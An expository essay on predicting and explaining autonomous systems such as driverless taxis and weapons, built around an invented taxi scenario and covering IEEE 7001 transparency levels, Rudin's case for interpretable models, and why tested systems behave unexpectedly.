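# Predicting and explaining what autonomous systems do, for operators and the public

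## What it means to predict and to explain an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its actions in response to its surroundings, without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, some drones and weapons, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Their makers set the goals and limits, but the systems work out the particular steps as they go, so nobody can consult a list of instructions to find out what they will do next. People have to predict what these systems will do, and they want an explanation when the systems surprise them.

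Autonomy comes in degrees. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes it as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals. The summary distinguishes autonomy from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action, because people can give a very capable system little freedom or a crude one a great deal. It also finds that some definitions of autonomous weapons are based on the technology inside, others on the role left to a human, and others on the tasks the system can carry out alone. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares the official definitions that states and international bodies use, and concludes that the differences in emphasis lead to different ways of handling the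 ethical and legal problems.

In an invented but ordinary case, a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger along a city street in the early evening. It comes to a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights, where a woman is standing at the kerb. The taxi brakes hard and stops, though nobody told it to, and the van behind stops just in time. In a control room across town, a remote operator sees an alert on her screen. She watches several taxis at once and can tell a stopped one to go on or pull over.

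### The terms, and how usage differs

Predictability is the degree to which a given person can say in advance what the system will do in a given situation. An engineer with the test records may know that the taxi brakes whenever somebody at the kerb faces the road, but the woman at the kerb does not. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), a survey of what governments have said about autonomous weapons, likewise ties predictability to a particular user in a particular context of use. Spazian and colleagues also hold that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, since it depends on the people involved and on the surroundings. A manufacturer's claim that a taxi is "predictable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and in which situations.

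Other authors define predictability differently. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define it as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether the behaviour is correct or incorrect. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the subject as a research field, defines it more narrowly as whether one can anticipate measurable results such as performance and safety. arc42, a reference site on software quality, records a third usage from human–computer interaction, in which a system is predictable if a user can forecast the consequences of her own action from the system's current state. A taxi that always brakes at the same corner for no good reason is highly predictable by the first definition. By the third, its predictability depends on whether the passenger knows what will happen when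 she presses the stop button.

An explanation is an account of why the system acted as it did, in terms its recipient can use. Explainability is the degree to which somebody can give such an account to a given person for a given purpose. In a 2024 work on military AI, Wood uses the similar idea of making artificial systems understandable to the people with a stake in them. An explanation can satisfy its recipient and still be false. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that large language models can imitate how humans explain themselves without giving the actual reasons for an output.

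Interpretability is the degree to which an expert who examines a model can understand how it works. If an engineer can trace the taxi's braking through its software, the model is interpretable, but this doesn't help the passenger until somebody explains it in terms she understands. Transparency is the disclosure of honest, relevant information about a system, by the system or its makers, whether or not the information explains anything. A company that publishes its collision figures is being transparent, even though the figures don't explain any single stop. Many writers use the word far more broadly. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, puts explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability all under transparency. As a result, two parties can agree that a system must be "transparent" while one of them expects a data log and the other expects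 a spoken reason.

### Three kinds of predictability

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, distinguishes technical predictability, operational predictability and the predictability of outcomes.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or earlier use. For example, the taxi's cameras might detect nearly every pedestrian during a summer of trials. The taxi is technically predictable in that respect if they do as well in the first week of snow, but not if they begin to miss people in white coats. In announcing Holland Michel's 2021 study of data, UNIDIR warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform as well in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

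Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions in a particular deployment. For example, when a drone searches a building whose layout nobody outside knows, its operator cannot predict whether it will turn left or right at the end of the first corridor, because that depends on what it finds there. This is true even if the drone works as flawlessly as it did in every test, because the unpredictability comes from letting it respond to its surroundings.

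Predicting a system's action is not enough to predict the outcome, since the same action can have different effects. According to Automated Decision Research, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that some unpredictability is inherent in the effects of every autonomous weapon, because the user does not choose or know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. A commander could know exactly how such a weapon responds to a vehicle-shaped object without knowing whose vehicle will come down the road. The problem is milder for the taxi, whose engineers might predict the hard stop at the crossing perfectly but not know whether the van behind will stop too.

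Averages conceal a good deal of this. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the point with six imaginary driving systems, A to F, each of which scores 62.5% overall. System A's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. C and D depend on the two together in a fairly simple way, while E and F succeed and fail in patterns that only a much more complicated model could capture, if there is a pattern at all. For A, a logistic curve with a single input will do:

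p(w) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bw))

Here w is how winding the road is, p is the chance of a successful trip, and a and b are numbers fitted to past trips, with b negative if bends make the system perform worse. The owner of A can look at a map, work out p before departure and refuse the roads where it is too low. She can therefore give the taxi an operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. The owner of E cannot do this, although E has the same average success rate.

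The paper also argues that predictability should take priority over performance, but its illustration holds performance equal. It therefore shows only that predictability should break a tie, not how much performance one should give up to get it. A curve like this also gives only the chance that the trip will succeed, which is what a passenger wants to know before setting off. It doesn't predict whether the taxi will brake for the woman at the kerb.

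### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

Understanding how something works usually helps in predicting what it will do, but people can predict an action without being able to explain it, or explain one they could not have predicted. The table illustrates this with four invented examples of the same taxi stopping.

| | Somebody can explain the stop | Nobody can explain the stop |
|---|---|---|
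| **Staff could predict it** | The taxi stops at a red light. | The taxi brakes at one particular crossing every evening around sunset. Staff know it will happen and do not know why. |
| **Nobody predicted it** | The taxi brakes for a life-size photograph of a man on the side of a bus. Engineers find the cause in the recordings the next day. | The taxi brakes once on an empty road. The log kept no record of what the software detected, and engineers cannot reproduce the stop. |

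The remote operator can handle the sunset stop by knowing only the pattern, since she just warns the passenger and waits. But her prediction rests on repetition alone, so she cannot tell when it will fail. If low sunlight on a shop window causes the braking, the stops will shift with the seasons and may also occur at other crossings with windows. The engineer needs to know the cause to remove the fault.

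In the case of the photograph on the bus, the explanation comes after the event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats this as second best. It gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that what matters is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. This is plainly right for the decision to send the robot out, but it undervalues later explanations. Once engineers know that the taxi mistakes a photograph for a person, they can predict its behaviour near every bus that carries the same advertisement, and the next stop of this kind moves up a row in the table.

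A stop can belong in different cells for different people. The red-light stop is in the top left for nearly everyone, but the sunset stop is routine for the operator and a shock to a first-time passenger.

### Who needs to know what

Different people need different things from the same taxi. *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, argues that an autonomous system must be transparent to five groups, each for its own reasons: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and wider society. The idea contributed to a technical standard, IEEE 7001. Winfield does not list separately the people who design and test the system, or pedestrians, who do not choose to deal with it.

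First, the designer has to predict the situations the taxi will meet: a child behind a parked car, a cyclist wheeling her bicycle, a man at the kerb who is only waiting for a bus. Harel et al. (2020) argue that there will always be events nobody considered at design time, because people keep inventing things, makers deploy systems in very different places, and several overlooked events can happen together. Yet the system often has to handle such events correctly the first time, for reasons of safety, cost or ethics. A designer who believes she has listed every situation may build a taxi that stops where it is when it meets one she missed, even on tram tracks.

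The tester has to establish technical predictability, meaning whether the taxi's braking on the test track will carry over to the street. Spazian and colleagues warn that testing may not cover every problem a complex system might meet in a complex environment, and they count mismatches between development data and data from real use among the most common faults. The tester also needs explanations, because a taxi that has learned to recognise the metal stand holding up the test dummy will pass every trial, and the result will be worthless.

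A certifier then decides whether the taxi may carry the public. According to the University of York's *Pyramid of Predictability*, the old ideal was that engineers would verify every change under all conditions, trained operators and bystanders would follow tight procedures, and all questions of liability would be settled. Systems became too complex for this, so regulators instead set a threshold of acceptable risk that industry can realistically meet. The certifier therefore has to predict how often the taxi will cause harm and explain why that rate is tolerable. A certifier who misjudges the rate lets a dangerous service onto the road or keeps a safe one off it. A threshold that industry can meet may also be higher or lower than the one the public would choose.

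Once the taxi is in service, the remote operator needs to know what it will do if she leaves it alone and what it will do if she steps in. She has little time to decide, and Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, list short decision times among the stresses on an operator that make failure more likely. At the crossing, her camera may show a clear road while the taxi has stopped for a child behind a parked car, out of that camera's view. If the alert gives no reason for the stop, she may send the taxi forward. Her presence alone does not make the service safe, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites work on the false sense of security that a human in the loop can create.

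The maintainer has to explain a fault well enough to repair the right part, and predict what the repair will change. A technician who fits a replacement camera at a slightly different angle may find that the taxi now brakes late. If he cannot trace the delay to the camera, he will probably replace the brakes. Spazian and colleagues point to hidden interactions between the parts of such systems, which can produce unintended effects.

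A passenger in a self-driving taxi wants a forecast before the journey and an explanation when the car does something unexpected. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes passengers who, before a trip into the mountains in rain and fog, ask how likely the car is to get them there safely. When the taxi brakes, a short, honest explanation is enough, much like the one Winfield thinks a care robot should give when its user asks why it just did something. Without an explanation, a frightened passenger may open the door into moving traffic. A passenger who has had a hundred smooth rides may instead trust the taxi too much, even in a snowstorm it cannot handle.

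The pedestrian has no app or training, and perhaps two seconds to decide whether to cross. For now, she only needs to predict whether the taxi will give way, not understand why. If she guesses wrong, she could step in front of a vehicle that has not detected her, though it may be more common for both to wait.

If the van had not stopped in time, an investigator would have to work backwards from the collision to its cause. If she didn't find it, the same fault would remain in every taxi in the fleet. Winfield thinks such investigations need something like an aircraft's flight data recorder, and that operating an autonomous system without one should be illegal. Spazian and colleagues, writing about weapons, also ask whether those responsible reasonably anticipated the effects and took reasonable steps to avoid harm, so the investigator would also have to reconstruct what other people could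 have predicted.

Courts have to answer that last question, because liability often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a demanding test of whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designers foresaw. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, and that knowledge might itself count as foresight. A court that accepted only the first point would leave the injured van driver without a remedy, while accepting only the second would make the operator liable for every failure. The person harmed is also owed an explanation. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper by an organisation that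 campaigns on weapons, observes that civilian law has begun to treat explanation both as a requirement on the system and as part of the response to people harmed by automated processing.

Voters decide, through a council or parliament, whether driverless taxis may run and on what terms. They need a fair forecast of how many people the service will hurt, compared with human drivers, and a general explanation of how it works, which Winfield imagines as something like a science documentary. Without these, they may vote to ban the taxis after a single vivid crash, or to allow a service whose record they have never seen. They do not need to know why a particular taxi braked at a crossing.

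## Deciding what must be predictable and what must be explained

A company that plans to run driverless taxis has to turn these differing needs into written requirements before its engineers settle the design. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard on transparency and warn that engineers must design transparency into a system. They add that this can be very difficult for neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules. Explanations take effort to build, so the company first has to decide who needs one. Some people may only need to predict reliably what the taxi will do.

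### The case for reliable prediction

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that soldiers who use autonomous weapons need to predict them far more than they need explanations from them. Many of these weapons contain no artificial intelligence. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and a close-in missile defence system picks out threats mainly by speed and heading. In Wood's view, a soldier who knows when such a weapon works and when it fails can use it responsibly without knowing how to repair or redesign it.

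The harder cases are opaque systems, whose workings are too complex for people to follow. Nobody can foresee a drone's every turn in an unfamiliar space, but Wood points out that this is also true of a human soldier, and even of a simple program with a fixed response to every input. His test is whether people can predict what the system will do in a given situation. By this test, the remote operator needs to know that the taxi will stop if somebody is standing at the crossing, but not whether somebody will be there tonight.

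Wood argues that whether an explanation helps during a mission depends on what the human is doing. If nobody is watching the weapon, nobody can read the explanation. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every object, angle and light condition that might matter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. A supervisor who can override the weapon might benefit, but a short explanation will probably omit the subtle factors behind a mistake, and she won't have time to read a long one. Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality. They might then assume that anyone can run an explainable system, and cut back on training.

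Wood would rather have handlers who train with one system and know it as well as a dog handler knows a dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, and knows which one means he should reach for the leash. A stranger who read that one kind is faster and more frantic wouldn't know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist might be better than Wood at explaining dogs in general but worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

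The comparison makes a good case for familiarity, but a software update may change how a whole fleet of taxis brakes overnight, and dogs don't change that way. An operator who has learned how the taxis behave, but not why, won't know which behaviors still hold after the update. Wood acknowledges many differences between animals and machines. He also assumes that developers test their weapons in good faith and that the weapons don't keep learning during a mission. His case rests on analogy and reasoning, not on an experiment comparing handlers who receive explanations with those who don't.

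Wood's main historical example is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. He attributes this to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units, and concludes that an explainable system would not have addressed the cause. That conclusion is less certain than he suggests, because a poor interface is partly a failure to tell the crew what they needed to know, and a good explanation is one way of telling them.

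A parallel argument in medical ethics starts from the fact that doctors often do not know why treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Mistaken theories have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital should measure how accurately a system performs one specific task, compare it with the alternatives, and allow it for that task only. If the hospital picks a less accurate model because people can understand how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed.

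The standard counterexample is a neural network that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Its developers instead chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of testing reply that the network was right about who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is fair, but somebody had to notice the pattern before anyone could tell that the predictions depended on existing care, and accuracy figures alone would not have revealed it. A hospital that relies on testing therefore still needs somebody who can inspect the model, or who knows the data well enough to suspect the problem.

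### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that developers should build models people can understand from the start. A model is a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. The usual remedy is to explain it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which cases those are.

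An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the behaviour, and even close agreement with the system's outputs doesn't guarantee that. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in her data. A second model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions using race alone. An explanation based on the second model would wrongly attribute a defendant's predicted arrest to his being black, when the first model used only his age and criminal history.

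She also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. On structured data, such as tables of ages, offences or inspection results, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

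Her best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rival with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, both had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. CORELS looks for the list of rules f that minimises

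(1/n) × (number of the n training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Simplicity also reduces clerical mistakes. Suppose a clerk enters 130 answers on a form and has a 1% chance of mistyping each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With three answers, it is about 3%.

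Rudin proposes two possible rules for regulators. The stricter would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since it would force companies to try an interpretable model and let others judge whether interpretability is worth any loss of accuracy.

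Rudin's evidence comes mostly from health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and a table of prior offences is very different from a taxi's camera images. She accepts that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Her argument applies better to the part of the taxi that decides what to do once it has detected a pedestrian. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a similar division for robots in nuclear plants. A program that reasons with explicit beliefs, goals and plans makes the main decisions, while neural networks do narrower jobs such as recognising objects. If a taxi built this way braked for a photograph of a person on a bus, an engineer could read that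 it braked because it had detected a person, but not why the network classified the photograph as one.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, by contrast, argues that approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The disagreement partly depends on whether the recipient can check the explanation. A maintenance engineer can treat a doubtful explanation as a lead and test it against the taxi's log, but a defendant in court may have no way to test one.

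### Which recipients need which

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of both sides of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The distinction matters for a driverless taxi because it has no equivalent of a doctor to catch each software error before it takes effect.

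Wood's argument works best for people who only have to decide whether to rely on the system or keep out of its way. The clearest examples are the passenger deciding whether to set off in fog and the pedestrian.

The remote operator is a harder case. Like Wood's handler, she benefits from experience, but when the taxi stops for a child hidden from her camera, she needs to be told "person ahead, left side". That report of what the taxi detected can be short without distorting anything. She doesn't need to know how the network recognised the child. Rudin raises a related problem with COMPAS scores, which don't factor in the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who doesn't know this can't sensibly combine the score with the facts of the case, and an operator has the same difficulty if she doesn't know what is already factored into the taxi's decision.

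Wood and Rudin largely agree that designers, testers, maintainers and investigators need to know what causes a system's behavior, since Wood, too, thinks explanations are most valuable in design and troubleshooting. Certifiers need at least measured performance on a defined task, according to the medical argument, and Rudin's weaker rule would be a sensible addition.

Her argument is strongest when someone wants to contest a decision. Knowing that the system performs well on average is not enough for the injured van driver or a prisoner refused parole, because each wants to know whether it treated their own case properly. A court needs an explanation that is accurate for the particular event.

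### How IEEE 7001 makes transparency testable

"The taxi shall be transparent" is useless as a requirement because nobody can tell when the company has met it. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft from the engineering body IEEE that is meant to solve this problem. Under the draft, honest information counts as transparency only if it relates to the causes of an action or decision and is in a form the recipient can understand. The draft defines "explainability" as the part of transparency that non-experts can use, which is narrower than many authors' definitions.

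The draft keeps the five groups of recipients that Winfield set out in 2017, but adds bystanders to the wider society group. It gives each group a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). Each level describes a property that is either present or absent, because nobody can measure transparency with an instrument as they would measure energy consumption. An assessor can check, for example, whether a manual exists or whether a log contains the time of each braking command. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already offered when the working group wrote the draft, and the higher levels go beyond normal practice.

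The table gives the levels for two of the groups, in short form and as they apply to robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors and other moving parts |
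| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in text or speech | A log as in level 2, in an open or industry-standard format, that also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The same log, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | All of level 4, plus tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3, and one number shows every level it meets. The end users' levels are not cumulative, because a designer may supply a simulation instead of a manual, and a robot that answers "why" questions may come with neither. A company that claims "level 3 for users" has therefore not promised a manual, and a buyer who wants one must ask for level 1 specifically.

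A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. That is a very low bar, since a taxi with a passenger manual and no recorder would pass. Winfield and colleagues themselves regard a bare statement that a system is "compliant" as misleading, and want companies to report the levels for every group.

These definitions come from the 2021 draft. IEEE has since published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021, and a company that wants to claim compliance has to follow the published wording.

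One of the two procedures for applying the levels, the System Transparency Assessment, examines a system that already exists. Winfield and colleagues try it on RoboTED, an imaginary robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection. An earlier risk assessment had found, among other things, that a child might come to believe the bear cared for her, and that nobody could investigate an accident because the bear kept no log. With a log added, the bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public, and level 2 for each of the three expert groups.

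A System Transparency Specification sets the required transparency levels before or during design. For example, an imaginary company that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes requires levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. The company also records why it doesn't require higher levels. Staff don't need to question the robot because it has only a few simple behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds. Investigators don't need a log of the reasons for its actions because it does not learn. Writing down these justifications forces a company to show that it considered the higher levels and did not just overlook them.

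### A specification for the driverless taxi

The taxi needs more than the vacuum cleaner because it can kill people and its software learned from data. Winfield and colleagues recommend basing the levels on an ethical risk assessment, which covers possible harms such as injury, deception and loss of privacy. The table below shows what the result might be for the taxi. Passengers and remote operators both count as users, but they have separate rows because their needs differ.

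| Group | Levels | What the company must supply | Why not more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 1 and 3 | A short guide in the app, and a button that gives the reason for the taxi's last action | Few people would work through a simulation before a short ride (level 2). With level 4, they could ask about situations nobody has tested and act on a wrong answer. |
| Remote operators | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | A manual, a simulator, the reason for each unexpected stop, and a forecast of what the taxi will do after each command the operator can send | The draft does not define level 5. |
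| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | A design, lights and sounds that make clear the taxi is driverless and what it is doing; visible sensors and public information about stored data | Somebody at the kerb has no time for more. The company can publish its safety record separately. |
| Safety certifiers | 5 | The technical description, test evidence, a simulation model, the source code, the origin of the training data, and whatever else certifiers need to repeat the tests | There is no higher level. |
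| Accident investigators | 5 | A standard-format log of inputs, decisions and reasons, with software to display it | There is no higher level. |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, a process for ethical governance, and complete audit trails of all three | They can also draw on the certifiers' and investigators' material, which is already at the top level. |

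The most debatable entry is level 4 for remote operators. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. But the operator only needs to ask about the two or three commands she can send, such as "go on" and "pull over", and the taxi could work out the result of each before she chooses. An assessor would have to decide whether such a limited function counts as level 4. If it doesn't, the company should still build it and claim only level 3.

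Level 5 for investigators is expensive, and the company might prefer to stop at level 4. But without display tools, outside investigators would have a vast amount of camera and sensor data and would probably need the company's own engineers, whose work may be under investigation, to interpret it.

The levels specify which features must exist, but not how well they must work. A "why" button that always replies "for your safety" arguably exists, although it fails the draft's requirement for information relevant to the cause. The company should therefore attach a performance test to each important entry. It could give an outside engineer the logs of 20 staged stops and require her to identify the object and the decision behind at least 19 of them. For passengers, it could stage stops with known causes and check whether the displayed reason is correct each time. These numbers are illustrative,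 and a real company would have to justify its own.

Predictability needs its own entries, because IEEE 7001 sets levels only for transparency. Testers could show trained operators 30 recordings of a taxi approaching a crossing, each ending five seconds before the taxi arrives, and ask whether it will wait. They could then repeat the test with people who have never seen the taxi before. If only the operators do well, the taxi is predictable to its staff but not to the public, and more operator training won't help pedestrians predict what it will do.

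### Finding out what people need to know

Writing a specification like this involves guessing what people need until somebody asks them. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend involving all of a system's stakeholders, especially its operators, in designing explanations. They criticise two experiments, with 30 and 38 participants, in which researchers tested the system on users only after building it. Participants often preferred explanations that referred to the goal of an action, but in the larger experiment these explanations were also longer and more detailed, which may be why people liked them.

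Members of the same group had already tried asking people first what information they would want. They presented scenarios to 16 people with a stake in safety-critical nuclear work and compared their answers with the way people explain things. The interview study is very probably *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022). An open question about a specific scenario can reveal needs that the designers never thought of, which a list of features to rate would miss. Sixteen people are enough to discover kinds of question, but not to establish how common each kind is.

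The wording of questions also matters, because many people who are asked directly whether they care about ethics will give the answer that makes them look good. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by presenting short stories that contain an ethical problem and asking for a response. For the taxi, nearly everyone would say yes if asked directly whether transparency is important. Researchers could instead describe the stop at the crossing to operators, passengers and van drivers and ask what each would want to know at that moment.

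The same authors work through two questions about an imaginary rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. In the first, an operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. The rover answers from its records that its sensors showed an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. In the second, a nuclear inspector asks why it *can't* go to a waypoint that is too close to a waste drum. The rover has never tried to go there, so it has no record to draw on. It has to run the instruction through its own decision-making without moving, then report the rule that blocks it.

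The inspector's question is also a safety test. If the rover finds nothing to stop it from making the forbidden trip, the inspector has found a fault before anyone gets hurt. A certifier could likewise ask the taxi why it can't overtake at a crossing. Answering such questions requires software that can work through an action without carrying it out, so designers have to plan for this early. Luckcuck and colleagues offer a design and worked examples, but had not yet built the system when they wrote.

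*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) derives its requirements by comparing existing definitions from the literature instead of conducting interviews. The overall requirement is that the system be explainable (R0), under which there are nine more. The system must have a means of producing explanations (R1), and these must add to the recipient's understanding (R2), with suitable presentation (R3) and content (R4). Explanations must be correct (R5) and "good" (R6), which means correct and measurably helpful. Their timing (R7) and scope (R8) should be adjustable. The system also needs models of the recipient, the surroundings, itself and the explanation (R9).

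The paper also maps how these requirements depend on one another, which is useful to a designer. For instance, a company that promises correct explanations must also build accurate models of the taxi and its surroundings, because it will derive the explanations from them.

They illustrate the list with a traffic management system at a city junction. Alice is riding to work in an autonomous car when the system tells her, unasked, that construction work makes another route faster. Bob is driving an emergency vehicle and can't see the junction clearly, so he asks how to get through it. The system shows a route on his navigation screen, with live images so that he can check it. Alice can do without proof because a mistake would only delay her by a few minutes, whereas a mistake could send Bob into crossing traffic.

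Leue and colleagues therefore include correctness in their final definition of an explanation, which is provably correct information that measurably helps somebody understand. A false account would not count as an explanation. This sets a useful standard for Bob, but it causes trouble when the system has misread the world. When the taxi brakes for a photograph on a bus, its model of the surroundings contains a person who isn't there. "I braked because I detected a person" is the true reason for the stop, and the engineer needs to know it, but the system can't derive it from a correct model of the street. A better requirement would separate what the taxi detected from what was really there, and demand proof only that the report of what it detected is accurate. Leue and colleagues concede that a completely correct model of the surroundings is a problem.

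Their study is qualitative, with two invented cases and no systematic literature search, and they don't claim that the list is complete. The company's engineers can use it as a checklist, but they need interviews to find out what a particular operator wants to know at a crossing.

### Where the standard falls short

More transparency can make people trust a system too much. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation features made people overconfident in a model, and later experiments on operators examine this problem more closely. Because the levels count features, a company could reach a higher level while its passengers became less careful. Wood's worry about box-ticking applies here too. The taxi's performance tests should therefore include cases where the taxi is wrong, to see whether operators still notice.

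Several of the levels conflict with privacy. An answer from the robot teddy bear might reveal something personal about the child who owns it. The hospital vacuum cleaner avoids the problem by logging no personal data. A taxi can hardly do the same, because an investigator may need to see the woman at the kerb and which way she was facing. The company would have to limit who can open the recordings and how long it keeps them.

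Openness can also weaken security, because secrecy is often a first line of defence against attackers. The same source code that lets a certifier find a fault could help a criminal stop every taxi in the city. This is a reason to give certifiers confidential access. The five separate scales make that possible, since a high level for certifiers doesn't oblige the company to tell the public the same things.

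Trying to cover every autonomous system with one set of definitions causes other difficulties. The working group sometimes found it hard to foresee why particular people would want transparency, and therefore hard to decide what to require. Its members also debated whether raw records are enough or whether the system should interpret them, since interpretation can introduce errors. For the taxi's log, the safest answer is to keep both the raw records and the interpretation, clearly labeled. Neural networks also raise the question of whether a system is transparent if experts can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves as a whole.

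The draft gives no detailed advice on how to build any of these features, and some of the higher levels require techniques that were still research topics in 2021. Winfield and colleagues hope that more specific standards will follow for fields such as autonomous vehicles and health care. A standard for autonomous taxis, for example, could set a time limit for getting an explanation to the operator, which the general levels do not specify.

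## Establishing how the system will behave before it is used

Once the company has written its specification, its engineers have to find out whether the taxi will follow it on the street. They can test only a small sample of the situations the taxi will meet, and must infer how it will behave in the rest. To judge how far to trust that inference, they need to know what could make the taxi behave differently in service than it did in tests.

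### Why a tested system can still surprise people

One cause is an input unlike anything in the training data. A neural network that recognises objects typically chooses from a fixed list of k categories. It gives each category a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_k))

The probabilities always add up to 1, even when the object belongs to none of the categories. Suppose a taxi's network can label objects only as cars, pedestrians or cyclists, and a horse and cart comes down the road. If the scores are 6 for "car" and 1 for each of the others, the network labels the horse and cart a car with a probability of 98.7%. The taxi may then pass as close to the horse as it would to a car.

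Engineers also miss problems that are rare. If something happens once in 10 million miles on average, there is a 90% chance (e^−0.1) that a million miles of testing won't include it. But there are many kinds of rare event. If there were a thousand kinds, each this rare, a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 200 rare events every week. The driverless taxi company Waymo was driving roughly that much in October 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator.

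Tiny changes to an input can also have large effects. Take a simple model that multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight and adds the results. If the weights average 0.01 in size, changing every pixel by 0.001 in the worst direction shifts the total by 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10. A person wouldn't notice the change, but it could switch the model's answer from "pedestrian" to "background". Neural networks are more complicated, but tiny changes can add up in them too. Natural changes seldom all push the total the same way, but an attacker can search for changes that do. Even without an attacker, a small change can matter when a system acts on a cut-off. If the taxi brakes only when it estimates more than a 50% chance that a person is ahead, a shadow that lowers the estimate from 51% to 49% stops it from braking.

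Other road users add to the difficulty because they react to the taxi while it reacts to them. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a guide for American military testers, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) use the term "emergent behaviour" for what can arise when autonomous agents interact, and recommend testing such agents together, with humans among them. For example, two driverless taxis that always give way might each pass every test alone, then meet in a narrow street and wait for each other indefinitely.

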